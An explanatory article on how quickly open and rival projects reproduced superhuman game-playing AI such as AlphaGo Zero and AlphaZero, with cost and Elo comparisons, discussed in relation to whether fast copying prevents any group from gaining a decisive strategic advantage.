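# How quickly rivals copied superhuman narrow AI systems, and whether that kept them from conferring power

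## Superhuman narrow systems, leads and decisive advantage

In late 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported in *AlphaZero* that the program won 155 games and lost six in a thousand-game match against Stockfish, a recent computer chess champion. Within a few years, programs that anyone could download for free played about as well, as far as indirect comparisons can show.

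A superhuman narrow system is a program that outperforms the best people at one kind of task and does little else. The label comes from *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which sorts AI systems into levels by their generality and by their performance relative to adults who have the skill in question. A narrow system handles only a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, and a superhuman one outperforms all of those adults. The paper's examples are AlphaZero, Stockfish and AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Calculators also beat everyone at arithmetic, but Morris and colleagues class them as software without AI.

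It is unclear exactly where the superhuman category begins. Morris and colleagues put two programs one level below it, among systems at the 99th percentile of skilled adults: IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google DeepMind, counts both as superhuman. The difference matters little, since Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate.

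The leader is the first group to have a capability, and a follower is a group that later matches it. The lag is the time between the leader showing the capability and a follower matching it. Its length depends on the starting date and on what counts as matching. DeepMind announced AlphaZero in late 2017 and published the full evaluation in December 2018, so the choice of starting date alone can change the lag by a year. Cottier (2022), in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models*, counts a replica of a language model as successful if it comes within two percentage points of the original on the tests that researchers have run on both, and concedes that the threshold is somewhat arbitrary. Requiring the follower to beat the leader's system head to head would often give a longer lag for the same events.

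The capability gap is how much better the leader is at a given moment, and it can change even when the lag doesn't. If a follower always reaches the leader's level one year late, it is 50 points behind when the leader improves by 50 points a year, and 500 points behind when the leader improves by 500 points a year. If the leader stops work, the gap closes once the follower reaches the leader's level, however long that takes.

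Diffusion here means the spread of a capability from the leader to others, not the technique of the same name for generating images and molecular structures.

### What it takes to copy a trained system

Most of these systems depend on neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the output is good. Developers have to work out how to design and train the network, write code to implement that idea, find training data, and run the code on enough computing power for long enough. A rival copying the system therefore needs the idea, the code, the data, the computing power, the weights and skilled people, or a way around whichever it lacks.

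Anyone who has a system's weights can skip the training, which for AlphaZero took far more computing power than playing did. In its matches, AlphaZero ran on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's own AI chips, each of which Silver and colleagues judged roughly as fast as a commercially available graphics card. The published training curves cover 700,000 steps of 4,096 board positions each, or nearly 2.9 billion positions, and DeepMind finished the chess training in about nine hours only by spreading the work over a great many processors. With the weights and the code that used them, others could have played at AlphaZero's level on a few good graphics cards. DeepMind released neither, so they had to repeat the training.

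Sources of training data vary widely by task. AlphaZero needed no human games because it learned through self-play, in which a program generates its own training data by playing against itself. A follower therefore needed computing power rather than a collection of games. Networks that predict protein structures learn from structures that laboratories have determined by experiment over decades, and no amount of computing would have replaced that data at the start. Followers could attempt the task because much of the data is in public archives.

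In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that implementing someone else's idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even when the idea is free and legal to use. Sharing the code as well removes much of that delay. If everyone has the same code, Bostrom argues, the main remaining differences between developers are computing power and data. A rich follower can buy more computing power, but it is hard to predict how long finding a missing insight will take.

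People are the hardest item on the list to count. Cottier separates tangible products of research, such as code, data sets and trained models, from tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research ideas are worth trying. Tacit knowledge moves with people, and Bostrom names the movement of staff and interns as an important channel for ideas. He also notes that some firms do original research partly to build "absorptive capacity", the skill to use other people's results. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that a state could catch up with a leading AI developer by stealing its weights only if it has people skilled enough to use the stolen model and improve on it. They add that AI systems may come to supply some of that expertise.

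### Using, downloading, reimplementing, reconstructing

A leader can let people use its system through a website while keeping the weights on its own computers. A visitor might type in a protein sequence and get back a structure. People often say that a capability has "spread" when only this has happened, but the leader can still limit what visitors ask for, watch what they do and shut the service down. Such access can both discourage copying and make it easier. Cottier points out that people who can already use a model have less reason to build their own. But a rival can also train its own model on the answers it collects, a practice called distillation, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention recent accusations that AI developers have done this to one another.

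Downloading a model gives the user much more. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the leader cannot withdraw the copies afterwards. The user still needs machines to run it. By Cottier's calculation, the 175 billion weights of GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, take up about 350 gigabytes. They would fit on a portable hard drive, but the best graphics processor of 2022 had only 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model would have required several of them. Improving a downloaded model may also require the training code and data, which leaders sometimes withhold even when they release the weights. A leak or theft has much the same result as a download, but without the leader's consent.

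Reimplementation means writing new code that follows a published method, usually with newly trained weights. The follower has to pay for the training and work out by trial and error any details the publication left vague. In return, it gets a system it understands, can change, and can try to improve beyond the original.

Independent reconstruction means building a system to match a leader's result when the leader has not published the full method. Knowing the result is possible helps the follower, who may also have an outline of the method or test scores to aim for. The follower must guess the rest, and checking a guess can mean paying for another training run.

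These four routes leave the follower in very different positions. A biologist who wants one structure may need only the website, but a company that relied on it to compete with the leader would depend on its competitor's goodwill. The significance of a claim that rivals "matched" a system within so many months therefore depends on which route they took.

### Measuring a gap with Elo ratings

In games there is a standard measure of the capability gap. The Elo system, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for rating chess players, gives each player a number, and the difference between two numbers predicts how the players will score against each other. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as nothing. If one player's rating is higher by d, that player's expected score per game is

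expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

If one player is rated 93 points above another, 10 to the power of −93/400 is about 0.585. The stronger player's expected score is then 1/1.585, or about 0.63, which means they should collect about 63 points from a hundred games. The expected score is one half when the ratings are equal, and ten elevenths, or about 91%, when the stronger player is rated 400 points higher.

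The formula can also convert a match result into a rating difference: d = 400 × log10(s / (1 − s)), where s is the share of points won. In the results that Silver and colleagues report, AlphaZero won nearly 26 games against Stockfish for every one it lost, but the other 839 games were draws. Its share of the points was therefore 57.45%, which corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. In Go, AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's previous self-taught program, a lead of about 78 points. In shogi, or Japanese chess, it won 91.2% against the champion program Elmo, a lead of roughly 400 points.

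Each of these figures applies to a program running on particular hardware at a particular speed of play, and the gap between programs may change under other conditions. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, AlphaZero ran on four TPUs and 44 cores, and each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move. Elo ratings also give only the odds of winning, not the value of a win outside the game, and protein prediction needs different measures.

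### Decisive strategic advantage

The reason to study how long leads in superhuman narrow AI lasted is the worry that far more general systems, unlike a chess program, could give someone control of the world. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote this definition and explain it as the ability of whoever controls an AI system to take control over everyone else, for instance by military force.

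That is a very high bar, and a side much stronger than everyone else may still not meet it. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as cases where the far stronger side failed to get what it wanted. Iraq is a debatable example, since the invasion did bring down the government. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) uses a process instead of a threshold, at least for economies. It says a leader has a decisive advantage when its lead keeps growing and the follower becomes less and less able to contest it.

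According to *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace's (2014) summary of the relevant chapter by Bostrom, a project gains a decisive advantage if its lead in capability over the others is large enough. Faster progress widens that lead, and other factors, including the spread of ideas, also affect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point with imaginary capability levels. An AI at level 30 might allow its owner to dominate rivals stuck at level 15 but be of little use for dominating rivals at level 29.

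People who worry about a single AI project gaining power want to know how long leads last, because a leader has to use its advantage while it still has one. If followers match the system before its owner has turned it into weapons, wealth or control of something scarce, the opportunity may be gone. But fast copying also has a drawback for people with this worry. Bostrom imagines a developer that needs six more months to make a finished system safe. It can wait if it has a long lead, but if competitors are close behind, it may lose first place to somebody less careful.

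Researchers disagree about how long a lead must be to be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), thinks that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", while the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a guest passage in Grace's summary, expects new technologies to spread too widely for a small group to dominate. Superhuman narrow systems are relevant because they are real cases in which one group alone had a program better than any person at something, and others then tried to copy it. It is unclear how far these cases apply to more general AI. Cottier, who studied the copying of GPT-3 for similar reasons, calls the connection highly uncertain.

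Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, disputes the general view that trade and the theft of technology will always leave other projects only slightly behind the front-runner. Applied to past narrow systems, that view becomes the diffusion explanation, which is that they gave nobody a decisive edge because rivals matched them too soon. The competing explanations are that the stakes were low, that slow downstream steps (such as the laboratory work that follows a protein prediction) held up the gains, that there are limits to what skill can win, and that the owners gave the results away. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) argues for the limits on skill from AlphaZero's failure to find any secret shortcut in chess.

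## Copying a published method: Go programs after AlphaGo Zero

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, each trying to control more of the board. On 19 October 2017 DeepMind published *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), which described AlphaGo Zero, a program that had learned the game from the rules alone by playing against itself. The paper reported that AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against an earlier AlphaGo that had defeated a human champion.

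DeepMind explained the method but did not release its code or weights, so anyone copying it had to write the software, fill in the missing details and pay for the training. A volunteer project published its code within days of the paper, and about six months after it Facebook had a program that beat top professionals. By June 2019, a programmer at a trading firm had matched Facebook's program with about a fiftieth of the computation.

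### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero both train in a cycle. A neural network plays games against itself using a search algorithm, training on those games improves the network, and the improved network plays the next games.

The network takes in a board position and produces two outputs, a policy and a value. The policy is a quick guess at what to play, given as a probability for each possible move. The value estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) writes this as (p, v) = f_θ(s), where s is the position, p the policy, v the value and θ the weights. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

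Before each move, the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations. Each simulation starts at the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that is new to the search. The network estimates the value of that position, and the program adds the estimate to a running average for every move along the line. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600.

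At each step of a simulation, the program follows the move with the highest score under a formula called PUCT. Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives it in this form, with the constant renamed k here:

PUCT(c) = V(c) + k × P(c) × √(total visits to all moves) / (1 + N(c))

V(c) is the average value found so far after move c, P(c) is the probability that the network gave the move, and N(c) is the number of simulations that have tried it. V(c) favours moves that have turned out well. The rest of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly but the search has barely tried, and it shrinks as N(c) grows.

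Suppose the program has run 100 simulations, split between two moves, and k is 1.1, the value Wu used. Move A has 80 visits, an average value of 0.10 and a probability of 0.7, so its score is 0.10 + 1.1 × 0.7 × 10/81, or about 0.195. Move B has 20 visits, an average value of 0.05 and a probability of 0.3, so its score is about 0.207. The next simulation therefore tries B, even though A has the higher average value. If the averages stay the same, the simulation after that also tries B, and then A has the higher score again.

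When the search ends, the moves' shares of the visits form a new set of probabilities, written π. In the example, the search has shifted the network's guess from 70% for A and 30% for B to about 80% and 20%. Because the search has looked ahead, π is usually better than the network's guess. The program picks its move according to π and keeps playing both sides until the game ends. During training it also mixes random noise into the network's probabilities for the current position, so that it sometimes tries moves to which the network gave little probability.

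Each position from the finished game then becomes a training example, together with its π and the final result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this quantity, the loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² is the squared error of the value estimate. If the network estimated the value at 0.1 and the player went on to win (z = 1), the error is 0.81. The term −π · log p measures how badly the policy fits the result of the search. If the policy gives two moves probabilities of 70% and 30% and the search gives them 80% and 20%, this term is about 0.526. It would fall to its minimum of about 0.500 if the policy matched the search. The last term keeps the weights small, which helps stop the network from fitting the quirks of particular games.

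Training teaches the network to guess immediately what the search needed hundreds of simulations to find. The next search starts from these better guesses and can improve on them.

In AlphaGo Zero, each new network played 400 games against the current best one and replaced it only if it won at least 55%. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest weights. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019), the paper on Facebook's copy, compared the two procedures by training small networks for 12 hours with each. The network trained AlphaZero's way won all 100 games against the other. The paper suggests it won because training was faster, since the self-play machines no longer had to stop and wait.

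### What the papers left out

To build their copy, Tian and colleagues drew up a table of settings, with a question mark wherever DeepMind's papers were silent or ambiguous. These are some of its rows:

| Setting | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaZero | ELF OpenGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUCT constant | ? | ? | 1.5 |
| Virtual loss constant | ? | ? | 1.0 |
| Simulations per move in self-play | 1,600 | 800 | 1,600 |
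| Games kept for training | 500,000 | ? | 500,000 |
| Chips that played the games | ? | 5,000 TPUs | 2,000 GPUs |
| Chips that updated the network | 64 GPUs | 64 TPUs | 8 GPUs |

The PUCT constant controls how widely the search explores. If it is too low, the search misses good moves that looked poor at first, and if it is too high, the search covers too many moves to look far ahead. When several processes search the same tree at once, each temporarily records a "virtual loss" on the line it is exploring so that the others explore different lines.

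Bad guesses at these numbers could make the program much weaker. Tian and colleagues tested different virtual loss constants by playing each version of their program against one that used 1.0. A constant of 0.5 made almost no difference, but the program won only 22% of its games with 0.1 and 30% with 5.0. To choose the PUCT constant, they had to compare several shortened training runs. It was also unclear whether the training targets should reflect all the search's visits throughout the game, or only the most visited move after the opening.

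In December 2018, DeepMind published pseudocode (a simplified outline of the program) with the full AlphaZero paper, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. By then, volunteers had been training their copy for a year and Facebook's program had already beaten professionals.

Other problems were engineering details that no settings table would have covered. GPUs, the graphics processors that most followers had, run these networks efficiently only when they evaluate many positions at once, so Facebook put 32 self-play programs on each GPU. A common technique for stabilising training used out-of-date averages, which weakened the network until the team replaced them. Early in training, the network overestimated White's chances so much that Black kept resigning, which left too little variety in the games. The team also once accidentally gave the policy 1/362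 of its proper weight in the loss. The program still reached a good amateur level before its progress almost stopped, so an error like that must be easy to miss.

Followers could therefore take the method from the published papers, but they still had to tune it. Tuning took a well-staffed laboratory months at most, and the details missing from the papers don't seem to have stopped anyone with enough computing power.

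### Leela Zero: training by volunteers

Gian-Carlo Pascutto, who had already written a Go program called Leela, released Leela Zero in October 2017, days after the AlphaGo Zero paper. According to its documentation, Leela Zero was a "fairly faithful reimplementation" of the system in the paper, but it came without trained weights. With DeepMind's weights, it would have been far stronger than the best humans even on a single good graphics card. Recomputing them would take about 1,700 years on ordinary hardware, according to the documentation.

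The documentation doesn't show how Pascutto reached that figure, but a rough calculation for AlphaZero gives a similar order of magnitude. AlphaZero's Go training in the 2017 preprint took 21 million games. If a game lasts 200 moves and each move takes 800 network evaluations, the total is over three trillion evaluations. A machine doing 100 evaluations a second would need more than a thousand years.

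But self-play is easy to divide because one game doesn't depend on another, so 1,700 machines could do 1,700 machine-years of work in a year. Volunteers with a graphics card downloaded a small program that fetched the current network from a server, played games in the background and uploaded each one when it finished. Some people without a suitable card used free trials from cloud computing companies. The project also reduced the computation needed by starting with small networks and moving to larger ones as play improved.

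Pascutto's design for Leela Zero corrected at least one flaw in AlphaGo Zero's network, a slight imbalance that made the edge of the board easier to detect when playing Black. But according to Wu, bugs slowed learning over the first 10% to 15% of Leela Zero's training run.

David Wu, who created the Go program KataGo, wrote in 2019 on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street that Leela Zero took more than a year to reach the top level. At various points, Leela Zero also learned from games played by Facebook's networks, which were then stronger. Its last networks were well ahead of Facebook's, though they were also twice as deep. The project ended in February 2021, long after KataGo had overtaken it. Volunteers used the same approach for chess in Leela Chess Zero.

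### ELF OpenGo: a company repeats the work

Facebook could copy the method in weeks, while volunteers took a year. Its AI laboratory already had a Go program called Darkforest, a platform called ELF for training programs to play games, and 2,000 of Nvidia's V100 data-centre GPUs. Facebook AI Research (2019) said its motive was open science, because other laboratories couldn't examine AlphaZero or build on it.

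In April 2018 Facebook trained a prototype Go program that went on to win all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30, playing five against each. The professionals were Kim Ji-seok (ranked third), Shin Jin-seo (ranked fifth), Park Yeonghun and Choi Cheolhan. The program ran on a single V100 GPU and took up to 50 seconds a move, enough for about 80,000 simulations. The professionals had no time limit and stood to earn extra money for winning.

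The prototype also beat Leela Zero, then the strongest open-source Go program, by 980 games to 18. That score corresponds to a lead of roughly 700 Elo points. Both programs had 50 seconds a move, but Leela Zero used its network from 25 April 2018, about six months into its training.

If the standard is beating the best professionals, Facebook lagged AlphaGo Zero by about six months. Measured from AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in March 2016, the lag was about two years, although DeepMind had needed most of that time to find the self-taught method. If the standard is playing as well as AlphaGo Zero, nobody outside DeepMind can measure the lag, because followers never had DeepMind's program to play against. Tian and colleagues describe their network of 20 blocks, or groups of layers, only as "arguably comparable" to DeepMind's networks of that size.

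The prototype also wasn't usable as a scientific result, because the team had changed the code during training and couldn't repeat the run. So they trained a new network from scratch for their February 2019 paper. The new network never played professionals, so the case that it was superhuman rests on its results against the prototype, which put it about 150 Elo points ahead.

The paper's introduction gives 9 days on 2,000 GPUs for that second run, but its section on training gives about 16 days. The 16 days cover all 1.5 million training steps, but the team chose its final network from step 1.29 million, which the run would have reached after nearly 14 days. Wu uses 13 to 14 days for the same reason, and *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) gives two weeks. The original paper never explains the 9 days, which at a steady pace would correspond to about 840,000 steps, somewhat before the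 network drew level with the prototype.

Facebook released its Go program's code and weights, along with 20 million self-play games and 1,500 intermediate networks. People who wanted a superhuman Go program could then download one instead of reimplementing it. An official of the Korea Baduk Association, the country's Go federation, told Facebook that almost every competitive professional in Korea was using the program to analyse games.

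Facebook's copy, ELF OpenGo, shared AlphaGo Zero's difficulty in learning ladders. In a ladder, one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board in a long forced sequence, and the result may depend on a single stone at the far side. Human beginners grasp the idea after a few examples, but AlphaGo Zero learned it very late in training, and ELF OpenGo still made mistakes in ladders at the end of its training.

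In their February 2019 paper, Tian and colleagues listed many other copies. PhoenixGo, AQ and MiniGo were open source and about as strong as Leela Zero. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), Tencent, the Chinese company that developed PhoenixGo, also released a trained network for it. FineArt, Golaxy, DeepZen, Dolbaram and Baduki were proprietary. Including Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, there were ten programs within 16 months, although the proprietary developers published too little for outsiders to judge how closely they followed DeepMind.

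### KataGo: the same result for much less

David Wu began KataGo as a personal project outside work, and Jane Street later helped with the computing. Wu could not do a full training run like AlphaZero's, so he looked for ways to make the program learn more from each game. KataGo still started from random play and used no human games.

The network's two outputs need different kinds of training data. The value output learns from the result of the game, a single win or loss after hundreds of moves, so it benefits from many games even if the play is hasty. The policy output gets an example from every move but needs deep searches, since a shallow search hardly changes the network's guess. AlphaZero's compromise was 800 simulations on every move. KataGo instead runs a full search on a random quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, a method Wu calls playout cap randomization. It trains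 only on the moves with full searches. Early in the main run, the limits were 600 and 100 simulations. The average was 225 a move, so KataGo could play more than twice as many games as it would have with 600 throughout.

Policy target pruning deals with a side effect of the random noise, which makes the search try unlikely moves, most of them bad. In AlphaZero those wasted visits still count in π, so the network learns to give bad moves a little probability. KataGo explores unlikely moves even more, guaranteeing each one a minimum number of simulations once the search has tried it. But before training, KataGo removes the visits that the ordinary PUCT rule would not have chosen. If an unlikely move turns out to be good, it keeps its visits.

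Global pooling changes the network itself. Networks of this type process the board in small neighbourhoods, so information takes many layers to cross it. KataGo's network has layers at several places that calculate averages and maximums over the whole board and feed them back to every point. This helps in Go because of ko, a rule against immediate recapture that can make a fight in one corner depend on threats in another.

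The ownership and score targets give the network more to learn from each game. KataGo's network is trained to predict the winner, as AlphaZero's is, but also who will own each point at the end and the winning margin. If a player loses because of a misjudged group in one corner, the result alone doesn't show which part of the board was responsible, but the ownership target produces a large error in that corner. Another target, the auxiliary policy target, trains the network to predict the opponent's next move.

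Wu measured each idea's contribution by repeating about two days of training without it. The table gives each version's Elo rating after the same amount of self-play computing, and how many times longer it took than the full version to reach that rating.

| Version of KataGo | Elo | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Full version | 1329 | 1.00 |
| Without playout cap randomization | 1242 | 1.37 |
| Without forced simulations and target pruning | 1276 | 1.25 |
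| Without global pooling | 1153 | 1.60 |
| Without the auxiliary policy target | 1255 | 1.30 |
| Without ownership and score targets | 1139 | 1.65 |
| Without Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1168 | 1.55 |

The last row covers information that KataGo computes and gives the network as input, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder. No single idea accounts for most of the gain. The factors multiply to about 9.1, and those for the four techniques that might carry over to other games multiply to about 3.6. Multiplying assumes that the gains don't overlap, which Wu didn't test. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, because several techniques were still becoming more useful when the short runs stopped.

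KataGo's main training run took 19 days in May and June 2019 and used at most 28 V100 GPUs. In three 400-game matches against ELF OpenGo, KataGo won between 60% and 64% of the games, a lead of about 70 to 95 Elo points.

### What each run cost

Wu estimates that AlphaZero's main Go run took about 41 TPU-years of computing, ELF OpenGo about 74 GPU-years and KataGo about 1.4 GPU-years. A GPU-year is one GPU running for a year. ELF's total comes from 2,000 GPUs running for about 13.5 days up to the final network, and KataGo's from an average of about 27 GPUs running for 19 days.

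Wu's figure of 41 TPU-years for AlphaZero is less reliable. It equals 5,000 TPUs running for three days, but Wu doesn't explain the choice of three days, and neither of DeepMind's papers gives that time for Go. The 2017 preprint gives 34 hours, or about 19 TPU-years. The December 2018 paper by Silver and colleagues gives 13 days for the same number of training steps, or about 178 TPU-years.

TPU-years cannbe converted to GPU-years at a fixed rate. DeepMind roughly equated one TPU with one graphics card, but added that the designs are not directly comparable. Tian and colleagues found that AlphaGo Zero's self-play produced 2.5 moves per second on a TPU, while their own software produced about one on a V100. They also cite a benchmark in which one TPU matched eight V100s at training an image classifier, which is a different task. Depending on the comparison used, AlphaZero's 41 TPU-years might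 equal about 40, 100 or more than 300 GPU-years. Facebook's 74 GPU-years therefore do not show that it needed more computing than DeepMind.

The comparison between ELF and KataGo is much more reliable because both used V100s. The ratio of 74 to 1.4 is about 53. Wu also compared them by the number of network evaluations, adjusted for network size, which avoids differences in hardware, and again got a factor of about 50. By the same measure, KataGo learned about ten times as efficiently as Leela Zero.

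Part of the gap may come from waste in the ELF run rather than from better methods in KataGo. Tian and colleagues noticed afterwards that half the training steps might have given a similar result, which would have reduced ELF's total to about 43 GPU-years and the ratio to about 30. All these figures also leave out salaries and failed experiments. KataGo's 1.4 GPU-years don't include a week-long run in February 2019 that used up to 35 GPUs and stopped at a barely superhuman level, though Wu learned a good deal from it.

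Even a 30-fold reduction in the computing power required changes who can copy a method. In 2018, training a superhuman Go program in a few weeks took a company with thousands of GPUs, and volunteers without them needed more than a year. In 2019, 28 GPUs lent by an employer for three weeks were enough. DeepMind's advantage in computing power lost most of its value in Go within two years of the AlphaGo Zero paper. Each copy also made the next one easier. Leela Zero trained on games from ELF's networks. KataGo was tested against both programs, and its developer adopted Leela Zero's practice of starting with small networks.

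### Open Go programs since 2019

The computing needed to reach a given strength kept falling after the 2019 run. KataGo's training history describes a third run, from December 2019 to June 2020, which overtook the 19-day run in about 12 to 14 days on 28 GPUs, or roughly one GPU-year. The third run lasted 157 days in total and used up to about 46 GPUs. Its network finished 737 Elo points above the earlier run's network of the same size. A larger network finished another 274 points higher with the same number of simulations per move.

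A public KataGo run followed, with volunteers supplying the computing, as they had for Leela Zero. It was still going in 2024, and anyone could download its latest networks. By then KataGo was winning more than 80% or 90% of its games against standard opponents that had far more computing power per move. In 2026 *Learning to Play* still pointed readers to ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and PhoenixGo as open copies of DeepMind's method.

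Open programs are now probably much stronger than the AlphaZero of 2017. The 2019 KataGo was slightly stronger than ELF OpenGo, and KataGo's successors are hundreds of rating points stronger still, so AlphaZero could only still be ahead if ELF was a very poor copy of it. This comparison is indirect because nobody outside DeepMind can run AlphaZero. DeepMind's published program also did not change, so the followers had time to catch up, and they kept improving after they had probably passed it.

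Programs that are strong in ordinary games can still fail in unusual positions. A later Jane Street post discusses a famous problem from a Japanese collection of 1713, on which every earlier program had failed almost completely. Wu trained KataGo for another week on 28 GPUs, with about 70% of the games starting from positions in that problem. KataGo then rediscovered most of the surprising moves that humans had found over many years of study and suggested three new ones. The post also lists large fights and unusual shapes as common weaknesses of superhuman Go programs, where humans can sometimes outplay them.

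### Does Stratego show the same fall in cost?

Stratego is a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and learns what an enemy piece is only when it fights one of their own. AlphaZero's search doesn't carry over directly, because the program can't see the full position. DeepMind's DeepNash learned by self-play and used no search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) reported that DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon and took third place there. The final training run used 1,024 TPU nodes.

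DeepNash was an expert player but not a superhuman one. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the top-ranked players who faced it beat it. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) adds that many strong players had left Gravon by 2022, and that DeepNash's opponents there didn't know they were playing a program.

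Their own program, Ataraxos, beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew the program wouldn't adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos also learned by self-play, but it added a network that predicts the opponent's hidden pieces and a search that uses those predictions to test possible moves. Its training made large changes to the strategy early and smaller ones later, which kept learning stable.

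Training Ataraxos took one week on 16 H100s, a newer Nvidia GPU, plus four days on four of them. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at under $8,000, against $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash, both at 2025 prices. The higher estimate relies on one DeepNash author's recollection that training took two to three months. Sokota and colleagues calculate that Ataraxos's main self-play run needed about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost and 1/30 of its games. Newer chips can't explain the smaller number of games, so better learning methods must account for a large part of the saving. The remaining factor of about 17 came from a lower cost per game, due to faster hardware and a simulator designed for about 10 million board updates per second.

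So over three years, the cost of strong Stratego play fell about as steeply as it did in Go, or more steeply. But Ataraxos, the later and cheaper program, used a different method from DeepNash and was the first to beat the best humans, so it didn't copy a superhuman system. Sokota and colleagues asked DeepMind for a match between the two programs, which would have shown how far apart they were in strength, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer works.

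*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also suggests that self-play can work with little computing power. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four GPUs, the program beat the two strongest humans by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18. There was no earlier system that needed far more computing power to compare it with, so the result doesn't show that the requirement has fallen. Training also relied on a simulator that runs more than 40 million frames a second on one GPU. Self-play needs this little computing power only where a computer can reproduce the task quickly and accurately, as it can with the rules of a game.

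## How an existing rival absorbed the method: chess engines after AlphaZero

Chess programs had been stronger than any person for about two decades when DeepMind introduced AlphaZero in December 2017. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a free program that volunteers had been improving since 2008. AlphaZero's lead in chess was therefore over another superhuman program that anyone could already run at home.

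Volunteers caught up with AlphaZero in two ways. One group rebuilt AlphaZero as Leela Chess Zero, which beat Stockfish in the main championship for chess programs in May 2019. Stockfish's developers kept their own search method and, in August 2020, added a small neural network whose design came from computer shogi. Since 2021 they have also trained that network on Leela's evaluations, so Stockfish now benefits from AlphaZero's method through Leela.

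### The matches between AlphaZero and Stockfish

In the December 2017 preprint, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28 (25 of them as White), drawing 72 and losing none. The resulting score of 64 to 36 corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points. Both programs had one minute per move. Stockfish ran on 64 threads, or parallel streams of calculation, with a one-gigabyte hash table for storing positions it had already analysed.

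Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* reproduces in full a statement by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, criticising most of these conditions. He said that Stockfish normally gives extra time to the positions that need it, and that a fixed minute per move made that part of the program useless. The version was a year old, its developers had done little testing with so many threads, and the hash table was far too small for that many. Romstad believed that a match under normal conditions would have had many more draws.

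Other critics objected that Stockfish had no opening book, a stored collection of good opening moves. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest" for this reason, though he thought a book would have reduced AlphaZero's margin without changing the winner (Klein, 2017, *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*). Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who worked on the rival program Komodo, said AlphaZero had in effect built its own opening book during training.

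Nakamura also told Doggers that AlphaZero was using Google's supercomputer while Stockfish ran on the equivalent of a laptop. That exaggerated the hardware gap. DeepMind needed thousands of chips to train AlphaZero, but the program played on four. In *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2018) compares each of the four to a graphics card that then cost $1,200, which would make AlphaZero's playing hardware worth about $5,000. Stockfish ran on 64 threads, far more than a laptop had, and searched 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. The two could not have played on strictly equal hardware, because Stockfish cannot use graphics cards or TPUs and AlphaZero's network was designed for them.

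The thousand-game match in the 2018 paper addressed most of the complaints. Stockfish had three hours a game and could manage its own time. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (Pete, 2018) reports that it also had 32 gigabytes for its hash table and used endgame tablebases, which list the best move in positions with few pieces left. AlphaZero's lead fell from 100 Elo points to about 52, and the share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. Romstad had been right about the draws, although longer thinking times tend to produce more of them anyway. But AlphaZero still won 155 games and lost only six, so Stockfish's poor conditions in the earlier match explained only part of AlphaZero's lead.

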